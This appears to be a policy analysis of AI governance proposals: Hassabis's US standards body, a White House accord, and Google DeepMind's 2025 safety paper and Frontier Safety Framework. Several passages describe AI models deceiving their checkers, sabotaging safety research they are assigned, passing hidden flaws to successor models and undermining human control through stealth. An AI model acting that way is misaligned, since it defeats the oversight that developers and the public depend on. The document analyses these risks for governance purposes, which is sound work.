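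Two details could weaken the plan. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could comply by handing over its model two days before release. And if the threshold rises as AI improves, a model that needed review in 2026 might be exempt by 2028 even though it is just as dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models might have today's worrying cyber capabilities and far worse biological and nuclear ones. A separate, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would prevent such exemptions, but the essay doesn't include one.

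The plan differs from the earlier ones in more than its leadership:

| Proposal | Who leads | What it examines | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 sequence | Countries jointly | Scientific evidence first, AI projects much later | Not specified |
| 2025 CERN and IAEA equivalents | Countries jointly, ideally through something like the UN | AI projects, to identify the risky ones | Not specified |
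| 2026 standards body | The United States | Frontier models shortly before release | Nothing at first, then passing the tests as a condition of the US market |

The 2026 plan is the only one of the three with a clear means of enforcement, and it needs only one government to begin. But Hassabis gave up much of what he had said was essential. In February 2025 he thought that anything less than international rules would leave nations competing. He now calls the American body a "strong starting point" for shared international standards, which is a reasonable change if he no longer expects governments to agree on anything bigger in time. The new plan also shortens the timetable from decades to months. He told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of 2026.

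### Who pays for the examiner

The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body that the labs pay for could ever tell them to stop. Hassabis favors industry funding because the body would need expensive computers and experts whom the labs would otherwise hire. He also told Axios that most of the board would be independent, with Turing Award winners among its members.

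The best reply is that whether the funders can stop paying matters more than who they are. FINRA's members must pay their fees to stay in business. A law could likewise require AI companies to pay, and let a federal agency overrule the body if it became too lenient.

But FINRA has thousands of member firms, and there might be only six frontier labs. If they split the cost equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget. In the voluntary stage, a lab that disliked its results could leave and withdraw its share. The objection is therefore strongest at the beginning, when the body would be setting standards and building its reputation. Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Public funding would avoid this conflict of interest, although a government agency might find it harder to match the labs' salaries.

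### Why China would take part

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* casts doubt on whether China would heed an American standards body, and notes that China had called for a global AI organisation open to every country. The only incentive Hassabis offers foreign companies is access to the US market, which would matter little to a Chinese company with no American customers and not at all to the Chinese army.

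The 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues contains a better case for starting with one country. They suggested that countries could refuse to import AI from places without certified oversight, as they already refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification. If Europe, Japan and India adopted the American tests, a Chinese company that ignored them would lose several large markets. Many countries also follow the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering standards without being full members, because they think the standards serve their own interests. China has its own reasons for not wanting its companies' models to help people make biological weapons.

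But Ho and colleagues warned that a club of like-minded countries can make decisions faster but may find it harder to enlist others later. China would be joining a system whose tests its main rival had written, with American national laboratories involved in the testing. The plan could probably influence Chinese companies that want to sell abroad. It would not stop a race between the American and Chinese governments, though stopping such a race was Hassabis's original reason for wanting international oversight.

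### Models that never leave the lab

A review before release would also miss models that a company uses only for its own research. This matters a great deal for self-improvement. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, spends five months using it to build a better one, and releases only the second model in July. The standards body might see the second model in June but would never see the first, even if the first had done most of the research and passed a hidden flaw on to the second.

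In the essay, Hassabis lists keeping control of "recursively self-improving systems" among the challenges ahead. The best defense of his proposal is that the body's scope could expand. Some of its recommended practices, such as vetting staff and protecting against hackers, already apply to the whole company. It would also eventually need information about unreleased models, because it could hardly coordinate a slowdown in development without knowing what the labs were developing.

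That reply shows that the plan could cover internal models, but as written it doesn't. To cover them, it would have to require companies to report when they begin using a new model for research and to let examiners test it then. Ho and colleagues had mentioned registering training runs and inspecting data centres, either of which would give an overseer earlier warning. This is the most serious of the three objections, because under the plan even a perfectly independent examiner with China's full cooperation would test a model only after the research was over.

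### From the essay to the White House accord

The Information reported that two of Hassabis's competitors, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, had praised the essay, but it did not expect their praise to get the plan very far. Praising the essay committed them to little, since the plan's first stage would be voluntary and the government was already pressing companies to submit their models for testing.

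On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, a more demanding proposal. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed. Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

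As in January, he supported a slowdown in principle but did not offer to begin one alone. The condition he had set looked somewhat closer to being met, since the leaders of several rival American labs now said they wanted a slowdown too. But the agreement did not extend to the whole industry, let alone the world. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells AI chips, argued against slowing down and urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Hassabis had also given up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August, so the decision to slow Gemini's development would no longer have been his.

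Pichai made Google's formal commitment on 29 September, when he and other technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and that six companies joined. Nvidia was one of them, which suggests that signing did not mean agreeing to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

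Like Hassabis's plan, the accord relies on American companies and starts as a voluntary arrangement, but it gives the companies more control. Hassabis wanted one shared body to set the tests for everybody, while the accord has each company run its own controls. If a company also picks its own auditor, the conflict of interest is worse, because an auditor that is too strict can lose the client. But internal controls can apply to a model from the day a company starts using it, so the accord could cover the research models that a review before release would miss.

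## What the 2025 safety paper leaves to government

Google DeepMind's researchers had already written at length about internal controls in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper, which lists Legg among its 30 authors, sets out a research agenda for preventing severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. The researchers call the agenda a roadmap rather than a solution because many of the research problems are still open. They also acknowledge that it leaves out most of what governments would have to do.

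### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues group dangers by cause, since different causes need different safeguards. In misuse, a person tells an AI system to do harm, such as attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, such as by giving a wrong answer that it knows will convince the people checking it. In a mistake, the system does not know that it is causing harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so fixing any one of them would not prevent the harm.

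The agenda covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, and often new norms or institutions that a developer is badly placed to supply. Their examples of structural risks include AI-enabled surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power and AI systems that gradually take over political and economic responsibilities.

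This choice matters for self-improvement because Shah and colleagues class "passive loss of control", in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI, as a structural risk. A company could hand AI research over to its AI systems in this way, with its engineers reading fewer and fewer of the changes they approve. The agenda has no plan for that case, which could arise without any user misusing the AI or any model acting against its developers' intentions.

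### The passages on governance and regulation

Shah and colleagues describe technical work as only half of what is needed and governance as "equally if not more important". Their main reason is competition. If one developer blocks dangerous requests and another doesn't, an attacker can use the less secure model. Even if four of five companies with equally capable models refused to help with biological weapons, an attacker could still use the fifth company's model. Similarly, if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". Shah and colleagues therefore want broad agreement on standards and hope their paper will help bring it about, but they don't say who should write or enforce the standards.

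They are also wary of regulating too early, which they think can reduce benefits without reducing harm. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains and did not make flying less safe. But the American deregulation of 1978 ended federal control of fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration kept regulating safety. The example shows that a government can safely relax economic rules when a safety regulator stays in place, so it is poor evidence against having one.

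Shah and colleagues' warning about premature regulation applies least to severe harm, the subject of their paper. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then tighten the rules. They reject waiting where the first incident could be a catastrophe, though they admit that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to do harm. They point to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to work out before any test whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

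Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper says that which harms count as severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. Human extinction clearly counts and a single self-driving car crash clearly doesn't. The paper suggests no procedure, such as a vote in a legislature or a ruling by a regulator, for deciding the cases in between.

The 2025 safety paper says better alignment techniques would also help governments regulate AI. Developers could train a model towards almost any target, so regulators could hold models to "fuzzy specifications". For example, a law might require a model to take reasonable care when giving medical advice, but it would be of little use if nobody knew how to train a model to obey it.

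The other mentions of government are brief. Shah and colleagues credit law, police forces and intelligence services with keeping deliberate severe harm rare, and warn that society will need time to build new controls for AI. They suggest that AI could be banned from settings with extreme stakes, and note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The first five sections of the paper come no closer than this to discussing an international agreement on AI.

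In their section on misuse, Shah and colleagues draw on rules from banking and biology. American banks must establish who their customers are and report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and it is a crime to split up a payment to avoid the report. Companies that synthesize DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. They suggest that AI developers could make similar checks before giving anyone access to a dangerous capability. But no law would require the developers' checks, and the banking rules work largely because the law applies them to every bank, so a criminal can't just move to a laxer one.

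In those five sections, Shah and colleagues give no task to a regulator, an inspectorate or an international body. The closest they come to an outside check is suggesting that external partners might try to break the company's safeguards, which would help avoid blind spots that its own staff share.

### Runaway progress and the lab's own remedy

This omission is most awkward where the paper discusses the speed of AI progress. Shah and colleagues propose AI-assisted safety research as the remedy for runaway progress, and they expect AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. In a process they call bootstrapping, systems that people have already aligned would help align their successors.

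They acknowledge that under this plan a misaligned system could sabotage the research it was doing, and that novel research is hard to check. They expect the handover to AI to be a riskier period, in which people must make decisions quickly. AI might also speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, in which case they think safety may need more investment.

That last possibility shows why the remedy needs help from outside the lab. Suppose that making the next model more capable and making it safe would each take people twelve months. If AI speeds up the capabilities work tenfold and the safety work only fivefold, they take 1.2 and 2.4 months. A careful company then has a finished model that it shouldn't use for another five weeks, and in that time a careless competitor can build the model after that. The careful company could put more people and chips on safety, but it would probably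 have to take them from the capabilities work that keeps it competitive. AI-assisted safety research can shorten the delay, but it can't stop a competitor from going ahead without waiting.

The paper's narrow scope is reasonable because knowing which safeguards work doesn't give engineers special authority on what the law should be, and a company that designed its own regulator would have a conflict of interest. Two of the paper's authors, Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2023 paper about international institutions for AI, so the omission doesn't seem to come from a lack of interest. Shah and colleagues may also have doubted that any public authority could keep up with a feedback loop measured in weeks.

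These reasons justify leaving governance out of a technical paper, but technical measures alone are still not sufficient. Shah and colleagues themselves argue that safeguards at one company do little if its rivals don't adopt them. Governance is what could bind those rivals. The speed of AI progress may also be less of an obstacle to outside oversight than it seems. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not make large jumps in general capability relative to the computing power and research effort put into it, even if it advances quickly in calendar time. If they are right, an overseer could require a test after each fixed increase in computing power or research effort, rather than every quarter. The overseer would need rules agreed in advance and good information about what happens inside the company.

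### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's working policy for severe risks. The current version, 3.1, was published on 17 April 2026 and refers to the 2025 paper for examples of safeguards. AI research and development has been one of the framework's risk domains since the first version in May 2024, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The framework is built on critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Two of these levels concern AI that does AI research.

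A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML R&D is machine-learning research and development) when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with that use "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Because the definition is in the past tense, a model reaches this level only after it has sped up progress, though Google DeepMind also sets earlier alert thresholds to warn that a level may be near. The company gives no figure for "substantially", but a doubling of the pace, which METR estimated for Anthropic, would presumably qualify.

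"ML R&D automation level 1" is much closer to a closed loop. A model reaches it if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities, with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "Any team" most naturally means every such team, so a model that could replace only nine in ten would not reach the level. A model that could replace them all at ten times the cost would also fall short.

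For each level, Google DeepMind recommends a degree of protection against theft of the model's weights, using a scale developed by the think tank RAND. It recommends security level 3 for the acceleration level, which may include measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. For the automation level, it recommends security level 4, which adds further isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. It warns that a thief with enough computing power could use an automation-level model to quickly reach far more powerful capabilities.

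The company also has to limit what such a model can do, monitor it, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal "governance function" must approve the case before the company releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk purposes. Further development doesn't need this approval, but the security requirement still applies.

The company may accept security below the recommended levels if it judges that adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This is reasonable for a single decision, since securing one model achieves little when an equivalent is easy to steal elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, they could all end up with security as weak as the least careful company's.

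### Models used inside the company

The framework covers models that a company uses only for its own research, which Hassabis's standards body, as he described it, would miss. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that safety-case reviews for advanced AI-research levels would extend to large-scale internal deployments, because these can be dangerous too. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" and gives automating AI research as an example. That is a better test, since a small group of researchers could set up a self-improvement loop without deploying a model widely.

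The framework is weaker on timing, because it requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release but sets no similar deadline for first internal use. The company tests models at various points in development and may look at how fast its own research is going, so it could well notice the danger earlier. But a model could do months of research inside the company before a full assessment was due.

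### What the company promises to tell governments

The promise to inform governments applies only if the company itself concludes that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company then "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this would help make frontier AI safer. The information may cover the model, its test results and the planned safeguards, subject to confidentiality.

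A model that could replace every AI research team at Google would therefore not trigger the promise if the company judged its safeguards good enough, and a government might want to check that judgement. The policy sets no deadline and doesn't specify which authorities the company would tell. The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), used the same wording.

Under the framework, the company also sets the thresholds for severe harm and decides how much risk is acceptable, although Shah and colleagues wrote that society should judge which harms are severe.

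### The April 2026 changes

Version 3.1 added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use the details of its own situation. A model reaches this second level when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company will then assess the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal uses, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

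This made an experimental threshold part of the company's policy. In September 2025, Google DeepMind had described almost the same threshold, but only as an illustration, in a separate section on misalignment. That section also included a higher level for models that might undermine human control undetected, even while someone monitored their outputs. The company had no safeguard for that level and listed the problem as future work. Version 3.1 combines misalignment and AI research in one risk domain and has no equivalent of the higher level.

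The update also raised the recommended security for the misuse levels, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. In a personal assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed this and the tracked levels but found the stealth threshold vague and the new governance section thin. The company does not disclose who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree. It may consult outside experts but does not commit to when it will do so or what they will see. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

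More outside review would make the company's judgements easier to trust, but they would still apply only to Google DeepMind. The company acknowledges that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For the automation level, it stresses that the whole field must adopt the recommended security. The company can't require that of its competitors, but a government could, at least within its own borders.
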